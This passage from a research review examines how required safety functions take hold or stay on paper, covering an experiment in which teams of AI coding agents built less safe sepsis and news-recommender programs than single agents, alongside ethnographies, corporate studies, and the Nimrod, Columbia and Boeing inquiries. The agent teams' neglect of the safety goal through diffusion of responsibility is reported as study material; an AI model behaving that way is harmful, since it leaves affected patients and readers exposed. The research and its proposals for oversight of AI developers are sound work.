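Nobody could meet both goals, and the test showed which one the agents had favoured. In the second task, they built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation and attract views, and again nobody could fully do both.

The basic team had eight coders and a project manager who split the job into eight parts. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. More capable models did not have larger gaps on the recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

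Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
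| Team with lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy, although it did not fully close the gap on the recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems and could hold up a part until its author fixed it. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not work either.

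Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the main explanation, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The same adjustment barely changed the document's benefit, which suggests the document worked by making agents more cautious in their own part of the job. On the recommender, the three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and even that could be due to chance.

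The effect of each arrangement is better established than this explanation, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments, though it had to support each one with a quotation.

The safety lead helped in this experiment, while the chief risk officers that Pernell and colleagues studied apparently made banks less safe. One likely reason is that the agents' lead, unlike the risk officers, had a fixed safety goal and could change the program directly. The agents also had no careers to protect and no investors pressing for a release. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about organizing AI agents, which a developer might use for its own research, than about organizing people.

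### When nobody can measure the true value

The clearest results in these experiments all depend on a measurement that the people under scrutiny did not control. The Gujarat experiment used repeat pollution readings, the California one used insurance claims, and the sepsis task used patients whose diagnosis the researchers already knew. But auditors of an AI company's compute would have no instrument for measuring whether an experiment was good safety research.

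If a second reviewer repeated the judgment and disagreed, nobody would know which reviewer was wrong. A bonus for agreement would reward reviewers for guessing the usual opinion, which could be especially bad for unconventional research. Srinivasan and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in a third set of tasks, in which agents wrote consulting proposals and a Claude model scored them for ethics. A second Claude model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the first's, but two models from one developer could easily miss the same problems. On these tasks, teams running on Opus 4.1 scored worse than a single agent, but they scored better than the single agent when an independent ethics lead was added.

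The argument against letting a company choose and pay its reviewer applies even in fields where no instrument can check the reviewer's findings. A reviewer who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient, and leniency is harder to detect when no measurement can contradict the report. But the Gujarat experiment did not estimate the effect of independence without rechecking, and an independent reviewer of research could still do careless work without anyone noticing.

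One way around this is to create cases where the answer is known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. Someone outside a safety team could plant a fault in a model, then see whether the team finds it and whether anyone delays the release. This would test the team's diligence and its influence on decisions, but only with faults that people already know how to plant.

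## Studies from inside organizations of how required functions take hold

A planted fault could show whether a safety team's warning delays a release, but not why the people in charge heeded or ignored it. To find that out, a researcher has to watch them at work, usually for months or years. Ethnographers, who specialize in this kind of observation, have done it in a few organizations that had to adopt a new rule. They can see who does the required work, what those people think the rule means, and how both change. Records often miss this, since an agency may perform a procedure for show one year and in earnest five years later but fill in the same forms both times.

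### Rules that took hold when the people changed

Tilcsik (2010), in *From ritual to reality*, followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure because outsiders expected it. The agency's established managers disliked the procedure and kept allocating money at their own discretion. But to keep up appearances, the agency needed people who could operate the procedure, and those it hired believed in this way of budgeting. As they gained numbers and influence, the agency began to use the procedure for real decisions.

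In Haack and Schoeneborn's model, outsiders close the gap by looking inside the organization. Here, people the organization brought in to keep up appearances closed it. Hiring respected researchers to make an AI developer's safety program look credible could have the same effect, since many such people care about the work. They would have to stay long enough to reach positions where they can make decisions.

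Recoupling was more abrupt at the urban elementary school where Hallett spent two years for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school had long accepted that teachers should be accountable, but it largely left them alone in their classrooms. Then a new principal began to supervise their teaching and hold them to the official rules. The rules now governed what happened in class, but the teachers lost routines they had relied on, came into conflict with the principal, and described the result as "turmoil".

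These teachers were already familiar with the principle of accountability, but they had lived with it on the understanding that nobody would look too closely. Meyer and Rowan call this a logic of confidence and good faith. A regulator that leaves a rule unenforced and then starts enforcing it should expect resistance even from people who never objected to the rule. This is another reason to set the end of any grace period in advance, so that nobody assumes the grace period is permanent.

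### Safety staff in university laboratories

The closest case to regulating AI researchers comes from an American research university with more than 500 laboratories. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) reports on six years of fieldwork there, using the pseudonym Eastern University. The university's scientists worked with radioactive, biological and chemical materials. They knew the properties that mattered for their experiments, but paid less attention to the risks of storing and disposing of the materials and didn't always know the regulations.

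Laboratories are hard to govern for reasons that would also apply to a frontier AI developer. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, list professors' professional status, outsiders' difficulty in following scientific work, and the loose connection between policy and practice.

In 1999, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected the university for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations. Both sides regarded all but one of them as minor, and the university had no history of spills, leaks or improper disposal. What troubled the EPA most was the lack of uniform practices and of any clear line of responsibility. One laboratory might be a model of good practice, while another had never had an accident but couldn't show what it did to prevent one. The university therefore had something like the reverse of ceremonial adoption, with apparently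 safe work and little formal structure behind it. (A clean record may also owe something to luck.)

Facing a fine and public embarrassment, the university signed a settlement in which it promised to build a safety management system over the next five years. The system moved responsibility for compliance from the university's safety specialists to the scientists and their departments. Each department got a safety coordinator to help, although some smaller departments shared one. The coordinators inspected laboratories and persuaded researchers to correct problems. Most were generalists with some laboratory experience. The biology department's coordinator, for example, had been a technician at a hospital.

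A team of ethnographers watched the system develop from 2001 to 2007. Some sat in on the committees that designed it, while others worked in laboratories and waited for the changes to reach them. The team also traced more than 30 compliance questions from when someone raised them until someone settled them.

For the first few months, the coordinators struggled. Many of the specialists regarded them as unqualified intruders and avoided them. The specialists had seen several management fads pass and expected this one to pass too. Department heads took little interest unless something went wrong. The official checklist was too vague to help. One item read, "Are chemicals stored appropriately when not in use?", without defining appropriate storage or how long a chemical had to sit before it counted as not in use.

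The coordinators could not tell scientists how much corridor space had to stay clear. City rules required main corridors to be free of obstruction, but inspectors had discretion, and the university's corridors were lined with bicycles, freezers and centrifuges. Scientists kept calling to ask for a number, so a coordinator asked a safety specialist for one. He had no number and instead judged each corridor from experience, considering the building, the people in it and what they did there. A city inspector had recently emptied a building until its corridors were clear enough, and scientists who feared for their experiments were begging the coordinators to find out what would satisfy the inspector.

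The turning point was a weekly meeting that a senior administrator had set up so that the coordinators could support each other and complain about professors in private. Within the first half hour, they were comparing problems and working out answers, and they continued to do so every week for several years. Huising and Silbey describe how the coordinators handled questions such as what may go down a laboratory sink. They told each other where the rules did not fit the work, asked anyone at the university who might know something useful, pieced the answers together, and settled on a general policy with variations for particular laboratories.

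The coordinators had no power to give professors orders. They gained influence by giving quick, practical answers and lost it whenever they had to admit they didn't know. They preferred to teach and remind scientists rather than punish them. Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation, and say it kept the laboratories "close to compliant" without completely closing the gap between rules and practice. The fieldwork is better evidence of how that gap narrowed than of how much it narrowed.

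According to Huising and Silbey, three conditions made this possible: outside pressure, unscheduled time in the working week, and senior managers who left the details to others. Under a required minimum for safety research, safety staff could easily lose that unscheduled time if they also had to do the paperwork for auditors.

The university's leaders were unusually committed to environmental protection and spent generously on the new system, so a lack of will does not explain the early gap. The coordinators didn't know what the rules required in a particular laboratory, and they couldn't find out from the manuals. Senior managers never saw how the coordinators solved this problem. If an outsider had asked these managers why the system worked, they would probably have mentioned the manuals, the training and the database, and another university that copied those would have left out the meetings.

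### Evasion and muddling through in multinational companies

Sandholtz (2012), in *Making Standards Stick*, compared engineering units of a single company that had to follow the same ISO quality standard. Some units made the standard part of their work, while others kept it separate. Neither the text of the standard nor the pressure on the company as a whole can explain this difference.

Crilly and colleagues looked for such differences between 17 multinationals. They chose the companies in pairs and threes from the same industry, with similar size and geographic spread, so that each group contained at least one company that carried out its social responsibility policies and at least one that did so patchily or hardly at all. The companies' formal commitments were almost identical. All 17 had ethical codes, mentioned social benefit in their mission statements and published social and environmental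 reports. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, whose members promise to follow a set of principles but need no certification, and the one that had not joined was among the companies that did the most to carry out their policies.

Crilly and colleagues interviewed company executives as well as campaigners, regulators, unions and other outsiders. They then looked for combinations of conditions that consistently accompanied decoupling or implementation, rather than estimating the average effect of each condition. To judge how easily companies in an industry could mislead outsiders, they compared outsiders' scores for these companies with scores from a rating agency that had better data. Outsiders consistently rated banks and food companies too generously but were well informed about chemical and high-technology companies.

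| Pattern | Conditions | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive decoupling | Outsiders are easy to mislead. Managers see social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk, and they disagree about what it requires. | Food, energy and mining |
| Emergent decoupling | Outsiders are harder to mislead, but they disagree about what companies should do, and so do managers. | Two in high technology, one in chemicals |
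| Strategic implementation | Outsiders are easy to mislead, but managers see business opportunities in winning their trust. | Food and energy |
| Routine implementation | Managers agree about the company's responsibilities, although outsiders do not. | High technology, banking and chemicals |

The evasive companies fit the usual picture of decoupling as deception. They put the unit responsible for social policy in communications or corporate relations, which address people outside the company. At the mining company, the executive in charge of compliance wanted colleagues to take safety and the environment more seriously, but said such concerns were "out of scope" because only the financial result counted. The executive believed in the rule but, without money or influence, could do little to change this.

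At the companies with emergent decoupling, headquarters mostly intended its policies to be carried out, but local managers interpreted them in their own way or nobody had trained them to carry them out. A campaigner who had visited one technology company's factories in China said that even the head office lacked information about conditions there. Greater transparency would help less at such a company than at an evasive one, because it wasn't hiding anything and its industry was already fairly open to scrutiny.

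Companies sometimes carry out their policies even when opacity would make it easy to hide a failure to act. Of two food companies in this position, one hid its failure, while the other acted because it wanted suppliers, communities and campaign groups to work with it. Those groups were wary of food companies because they couldn't check what the companies did, so the company had to earn their trust by letting them see more.

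One bank in the sample was probably implementing its social responsibility policies slowly rather than decoupling. Its record was mediocre, even though its managers saw opportunities in social responsibility. But it had adopted the policies only in 2004, shortly before the interviews, and its later ratings suggest that it improved.

Each pattern rests on only two or three companies, and the two decoupling patterns cover 58% of the decoupling in the sample by the study's own measure. The interviews also took place within about a year and a half, so they cannot show whether managers' agreement helped make the policy part of their work or resulted from it. Agreement did not always help, either. At another mining company, which activists often targeted, executives agreed on a narrow view of their responsibilities and devoted few resources to them.

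### Policies that companies carried out without knowing their effects

*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) compares two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, using 81 interviews and 70 reports, news articles and web pages. Interviewees at all four companies mentioned regulation most often as a source of outside pressure, followed by society at large and then other companies, so a difference in pressure is unlikely to be the main reason the companies' results differed.

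The researchers identified 13 social or environmental initiatives whose results they could assess. They counted an initiative as successful when both managers and the intended beneficiaries thought it had worked. In three cases managers were satisfied but beneficiaries were not, so the researchers did not count those as successes. Five of the seven initiatives at the water utility and the mining company they call SouthMining, combined, succeeded. Only one of the six at the tobacco company and the other mining company, which they call NorthMining, did.

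At the more successful companies, local managers found out what was happening around them and changed the program accordingly, and each change taught them something about what worked. Athanasopoulou and colleagues call this experimental implementation. SouthMining, for instance, consulted communities about an HIV program and responded to local concerns. Within three years, roughly 86% of its HIV-positive employees had registered and nearly half of those had begun treatment. (To protect the companies' identities, the researchers altered such figures by up to 10%.)

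NorthMining and the tobacco company tried above all to be consistent. Headquarters set standards for every site and gathered information mainly to reassure shareholders and the media. In one developing country, NorthMining partnered with local authorities so that the region would benefit from its mine. The company obeyed the law and paid its taxes, but the authorities were corrupt and most of the money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died. The company's head of legal affairs called the result "effectively a civil war". An auditor checking whether NorthMining had kept its side of the agreement might have found nothing wrong.

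The exceptions within each company support this explanation. Managers thought SouthMining's whistle-blowing program had made its mines safer, but beneficiaries disagreed, and the people running it had failed to learn what was happening on site. NorthMining's one success came from staff who had learned what was happening on site. However, the same researchers judged both how much staff knew and how well each initiative turned out, so one judgment may have influenced the other. They also relied on people's opinions of the results rather than direct measurements, and they did not realize that local knowledge mattered until they had finished the interviews.

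Managers at the two groups of companies also justified the work differently. About a quarter of interviewees at SouthMining and the water utility volunteered that social responsibility raised profits. None did at the other two companies, where many more spoke of avoiding risk. Athanasopoulou and colleagues suggest that managers who took the eventual profit for granted did not have to prove it for each project, which left them free to ask whether a project was achieving its purpose. A safety research team that had to defend its budget every quarter would have less of this freedom. It might favour research that demonstrates well over research that could show that the team's own methods are useless.

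Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company applies the same rules everywhere, but they have trouble seeing whether it learns from its mistakes. Athanasopoulou and colleagues therefore recommend asking who has the authority to change a practice and what the company learned from its failures. An auditor could ask an AI developer the same questions, along with which safety methods it had abandoned and why, and look more closely at any team that had never abandoned one.

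### Whether local freedom closes the gap or widens it

Local managers who adapted a policy helped narrow the gap between policy and practice at SouthMining, but they widened it at Crilly and colleagues' muddling companies. The findings differ partly because the studies define implementation differently. Crilly and colleagues required a company to carry out its policy consistently. SouthMining might have done badly on that test, since its head of central finance admitted that its many local projects did not always add up to a consistent policy. The EPA applied a similar test to Eastern University and faulted it for uneven practices, even though its laboratories had a clean record.

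The rest of the disagreement is about what happens after someone departs from the policy. A regional head at one of the technology companies withdrew from an education project, saying it lacked local acceptance. The decision may have been sensible or merely convenient, and head office would have struggled to tell which. The university's coordinators also allowed exceptions, but they had to explain them to each other every week, and the next inspector could discover a bad one. Letting local staff depart from the policy seems to help when other people learn of each departure and its results.

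Athanasopoulou and colleagues accept that consistent safety measures can reduce pollution accidents, but think experimentation matters more once a company wants to eliminate harm altogether. This fits Wijen's trade-off between compliance and results. It also suggests that an AI developer could decide in advance who may halt a training run and what evidence a release requires, while letting safety researchers choose their projects and drop the ones that fail.

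### Whether strict enforcement helps

Enforcement caused turmoil at Hallett's school, but at the university it started the process of change. The university would have had no coordinators without the EPA, and the corridors became an urgent issue because an inspector had emptied a building. At the post-communist agency, the composition of the staff had much of the effect that enforcement might have had.

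The university and the school differed in who had to work out what compliance meant. At the university, a group of people working between the inspectors and the scientists had time to find out what each laboratory could do, and a scientist who disliked the answer could argue with a colleague down the hall. In Hallett's school, the principal applied the rules directly to the teachers. The teachers also had more to lose, because accountability affected how they taught, whereas keeping a corridor clear did not affect the scientists' experiments.

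Pressure can also make managers defensive. Crilly and colleagues warn that aggressive campaigns may lead executives to think only about risk, and then to comply with the letter of the law and spend money on politics. Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats is consistent with this. Outside pressure may well be needed to get an organization started, but it provides no guidance on how to comply. A regulator could strictly require that safety staff have access to the engineers and get answers from them, while staying flexible about how the staff use that access.

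### Contact with the work and authority over it

The coordinators' example supports placing safety staff close to the people they oversee. The university's specialists knew far more about hazards than the coordinators did, but under the new system they were supposed to keep their distance from daily work. The coordinators were in the departments every day, so scientists brought problems to them. An AI developer might get a similar benefit from placing safety researchers in the teams that train models, although the researchers could also come to share those teams' deadlines and loyalties.

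The coordinators managed without much formal authority, but AI safety staff may need more, because the coordinators' interests mostly coincided with those of the scientists. A scientist who moved a freezer out of the corridor lost a little convenience and avoided the risk that an inspector would close the building. An AI safety team that finds a dangerous fault may be asking for a delay that costs the company revenue and lets a competitor release first. Being helpful is unlikely to be enough then, and a team with no power to hold up the release would depend on the goodwill of people who want it to go ahead. The compliance executive at the evasive mining company was already in this position.

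### How far the cases generalize

Nobody knows how common these sequences are, or how many other agencies hired believers in a new procedure who gave up, left or adopted the existing staff's habits. Huising and Silbey deliberately chose a university with committed leaders and plenty of money, so a less willing organization would probably find the same task harder. Most of the organizations also appear under invented names, which makes it difficult for others to check what happened.

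The findings are more credible where they recur in dissimilar places. In the laboratories, at SouthMining and at the water utility, people close to the work had to discover what a rule required or what a program was doing. Where companies lacked that knowledge, as NorthMining did in its dealings with local authorities, carrying out the policy was not enough. The idea that an organization's pretence can bring in the people who end it has much weaker support here, because the evidence comes from a single agency.

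Comparable evidence about AI companies would require someone to observe a safety team and the engineers around it for years. Staff can describe a turning point in interviews, but often from one side and in hindsight. Even long fieldwork seldom coincides with a disaster. Eastern University's laboratories came closer to following the rules while the ethnographers watched, but no major accident tested whether the new habits would hold.

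## Accident inquiries into safety work that existed on paper

A major accident can test an organization in a way that Eastern University was never tested. Afterwards, investigators can read internal documents, question the people who signed them, and follow one hazard through the organization over many years. Three official inquiries have examined organizations that had the safety function their rules required. The British Ministry of Defence had one when a reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and so did NASA when it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Boeing expanded its safety function after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and an expert panel later reviewed the result.

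A safety function can fail because nobody does the work, because people do it badly, or because they do it well and those in charge ignore the findings. The paperwork may look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. More money and staff may help if nobody is doing the work, but they do little for a team whose well-founded warnings never affect a decision.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Its writers identify the hazards, judge how likely and serious each one is, and give evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. British regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for military aircraft, including the Nimrod, which had been in service since 1969.

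On September 2, 2006, fuel entered a compartment beside a fuel tank on a Nimrod aircraft, probably from an overflow during mid-air refuelling, and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach the fire, the compartment had no automatic extinguishing system, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Three organizations had worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how all three failed to catch the fatal hazard, number H73 on their list.

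BAE Systems never properly assessed H73. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, its representatives gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team had delegated the project to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully. When the team later graded the outstanding risks itself, it classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said the explosion risk should have been graded higher than "improbable", which would have led to further action.

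Most of those involved in the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the analysis seemed a formality. Haddon-Cave (2017) writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped to write the safety case, and very few even knew that it existed. These people might have questioned the analysis.

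The Nimrod failure therefore came mainly from work that people did not do, such as assessing H73 and reading the reports, or did badly, such as grading the risk. Managers also ignored some sound warnings, but these did not include a sound analysis of H73 itself, because nobody had produced one. A 1998 report on the Nimrod fleet had described a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, but the ministry's logistics organization still pursued a 20% cut in costs. Another warning came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on a different Nimrod.

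Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were long and obscure and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process and paid less attention to whether the argument was any good. A transport consultant had already told an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. An auditor of an AI company's safety framework could easily make the same mistake.

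The safety case format may encourage this. People asked to argue that an aircraft is safe tend to look for reasons why it is. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, suggested that a safety case should instead argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave agreed, but still considers safety cases invaluable if people use them as an aid to thinking.

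### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle program

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck it during launch and damaged its heat protection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam in its *Report Volume I* (2003).

Reviewers had told NASA several times to make its safety staff more independent. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office that was independent of the programs it checked and had direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office within weeks but did not give it that authority. In 1990, government auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centers still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, and recommended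 central funding. A review team reported in 2000 that the safety organization was still not independent enough. By 2003, NASA had not introduced central funding.

By 2003, the shuttle program was buying safety services from the centers, so it influenced how much checking it received and helped pay the checkers' salaries. This gave the checkers a reason to be lenient, similar to the one Gujarat's auditors had. At the Johnson Space Center, one official held four safety roles across the center, the program and headquarters. Before each launch, he ran a safety review for headquarters while also advising the shuttle's program manager on safety. The Board concluded that he was expected to independently assess "his own activities".

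Some important safety work was missing. From 2001, the program no longer required its contractor to analyse hazards to the shuttle as a whole, only to its separate systems, and no office was responsible for assessing the combined risk. NASA's work on foam strikes was poor. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem without enough engineering evidence that they were harmless.

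Columbia is also the clearest example of managers ignoring competent people. During the flight, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team wanted images of the shuttle to see whether the foam had damaged it. The Board judged that the team was well led and had the right expertise, but the team had a vague mandate and little direct contact with the mission's managers. The managers had decided that the strike was a maintenance matter long before anyone had analysed it, and they did not authorize the images. They also believed, without studying the question, that nothing could be done if the damage was serious. The safety staff, whose job was to challenge such assumptions, stayed silent.

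In Tilcsik's post-communist agency, a function adopted for show gradually came to govern decisions, but at NASA real reforms gave way to old habits. The agency made real changes after Challenger, yet just before the Columbia accident it again had what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls "a silent safety program". Meanwhile, the shuttle's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. A safety function can therefore lose its influence even after an accident has shown why the organization needs it.

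### Boeing employees who certify Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has more than 1,000 Boeing employees inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but they must do this work independently of the company. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert panel to review this arrangement and Boeing's safety management system, its company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, conducted over 250 interviews and reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

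By then, Boeing had a safety committee on its board, a chief aerospace safety officer, a confidential reporting portal and an ombudsperson for the certifying employees. The FAA had accepted its safety management system in 2020, and the panel agreed that the procedures reflected international and US frameworks. But many employees did not know the system's purpose or their own part in it. Boeing counted how many people completed the training without measuring what they learned.

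Boeing had also moved its certifying engineers under new supervisors to separate them from the teams that design aircraft. Some of these engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so the panel described the change as "on paper". Boeing's written procedures also still referred to the old structure.

The panel asked Boeing for figures on how well its reforms to support the certifying employees were working. Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring them. Other parts of the system worked badly. For example, a manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion could also investigate that employee's safety report. The new structure made retaliation harder, but the panel thought it could still happen through salaries and the ranking that determines who is furloughed first.

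FAA staff also told the panel about cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that set aside decisions by certifying employees and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either group. The panel did not describe the disputes, so some of those decisions may have been wrong. Still, certifying employees who learn that the company can get their decisions overruled have less reason to object next time.

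Slow implementation probably explains part of the gap, since many of the changes were only two to four years old and Boeing had a plan for finishing them. But Boeing had promised the FAA in 2015 to put a safety management system in place throughout the company. The incentives were also weak, with product safety counting for only about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022.

### What the inquiries recommended

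All three inquiries proposed changes to who does the safety work and who can overrule it:

- **Nimrod:** The ministry should write safety cases itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. They should be short, concentrate on the main risks and go by the name "risk cases", so that nobody starts by assuming safety. An independent authority should regulate military airworthiness.
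- **Columbia:** An independent technical authority should control the shuttle's specifications and any exceptions to them. The safety organization should also be independent and have authority over safety oversight at every level.
- **Boeing:** People outside an employee's chain of command should investigate safety reports. Boeing should measure whether its reforms work, bring its written procedures up to date, and reconsider the role of company supervisors in auditing certifying employees.

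Organizations accepted most of this advice. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government was creating a military aviation authority less than two months after the Review. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) said that the government had accepted almost all of the 84 recommendations and praised the new authority's progress. That is encouraging, but he was judging reforms based on his own proposals and offered no measurements. For Boeing, the FAA announced in September 2024 that it agreed with all 53 recommendations and was tracking the completion of each (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024). Completion could be a misleading measure, because Boeing had already changed engineers' official reporting lines, and some of those engineers still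 answered to their old supervisors.

NASA had to meet 15 recommendations before flying the shuttle again, but these mostly concerned the physical cause of the accident. It did not have to make the organizational changes first, according to the Board's summary in Spaceflight Now. An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15, BTW Media reports. The next shuttle launched in July 2005 and shed another large piece of foam.

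Shuttles flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, until NASA retired them in 2011. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights in a row without a loss would be

(111 ÷ 113)^22 ≈ 0.68.

So even if the reforms had achieved nothing, a clean record was more likely than not.

The Columbia Board's best evidence for independent technical oversight came from other organizations. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which keeps control of technical requirements away from managers responsible for cost and schedule, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive, but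 the Board chose the programs because they had done well, and military and commercial launches may also differ in their rockets, budgets and tolerance for delay.

### Independence and knowledge of the work

The Nimrod and Columbia inquiries addressed different weaknesses, so their recommendations seem to conflict. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on Nimrod, but it approved reports it had not read. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases returned to people who knew the aircraft. NASA's safety staff were close to the program but relied on it for money and could not do detailed analyses of their own. When they disagreed with the program in a meeting, it almost always had more information. The Columbia Board wanted safety staff to be more independent of the program they checked.

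A reviewer therefore needs independence and enough knowledge to recognize a bad argument. An AI developer might let safety researchers work alongside the engineers who train models, but have someone outside that group set the researchers' pay and budget. The researchers would also need enough compute to test the engineers' claims themselves. The developer could still ignore their findings. A 2002 task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to a shuttle launch, so that it could stop a launch by withholding its approval. The Columbia Board thought this imperfect, but agreed that an independent body needed the power to halt preparations.

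### Hindsight and the accidents that did not happen

Inquiries study organizations that failed, so they cannot show how often the same arrangements do no visible harm. Other aircraft may have had equally poor safety cases and never caught fire. Shuttles flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and during all that time the safety staff depended on the programs they checked. The inquiries can explain how a weak safety function failed to stop a hazard, but not how much it raised the odds of an accident.

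Investigators also know which hazard caused the accident. NASA was tracking 5,396 hazards to the shuttle, and foam had struck it many times without destroying it. The Columbia Board acknowledged that it was seeing the blind spots in hindsight. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the Nimrod fire. That is plausible, given how close the fuel was to the hot duct, but nobody can test it.

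Evidence from before an accident is less open to this objection. Government auditors criticized the funding of NASA's safety offices 13 years before the Columbia accident. Anyone who read BAE Systems' reports in 2004 could have seen how many hazards were still open. The Boeing review was not meant to explain a particular accident, and it was already under way when a panel called a door plug came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024 (AviationPros, *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*). But it relied heavily on what employees were willing to say, and some of them mentioned that the company's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews.

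## Insider accounts of safety teams at AI companies

Investigators of the Nimrod, the Columbia and Boeing could read internal documents, but people who study safety work at AI companies seldom can, so they rely mostly on what current and former employees tell them. These accounts can show whether anyone acted on a safety team's work, but they come only from people willing to talk.

### Ethics staff without authority

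*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applies Meyer and Rowan's theory to people technology companies had hired to make their AI products fairer and less harmful. It draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff, at companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four worked on machine learning and had no ethics role.

Most engineers and product managers were friendly to the ethics staff and said they wanted to help. Difficulties arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Ethics staff usually could not order a change, and product managers controlled the time and money, so the ethics staff relied on persuasion. They found out who was influential on a team and presented each problem as a matter of product quality. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. Because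 changes depended on persuasion, a team with a sympathetic manager might fix a fault that another team left in place.

Performance targets made this harder. Teams had quarterly goals for revenue or users, and they expected ethics staff to argue in the same terms. An intern whom the researchers call James had to look for proof that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw any. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing its teams, and ethics staff could lose the personal contacts they depended on each time.

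People who objected to a launch put their careers at some risk. Another interviewee, Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to be the one who had to tell a team to cancel a launch, without the seniority to do it or any protection afterwards.

A small minority of interviewees described something closer to integration. Their companies required an early impact assessment for every product and a committee's approval for any sensitive use. Most of these interviewees liked the arrangement, but Ali and colleagues did not trace whether the committees ever changed a product. They also asked ten product managers they knew personally about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but the result is similar to that for the Nimrod's crews, very few of whom knew that the aircraft had a safety case.

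The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviewees' jobs also differed from those of safety researchers at frontier developers, who need large amounts of compute and often study models that nobody has built yet.

### Interviews since 2023

Later studies describe more formal arrangements. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The older studies mostly found individual advocates improvising. Those since 2023 more often found dedicated jobs and established procedures, and some companies had made the quality of safety documentation part of employees' performance targets.

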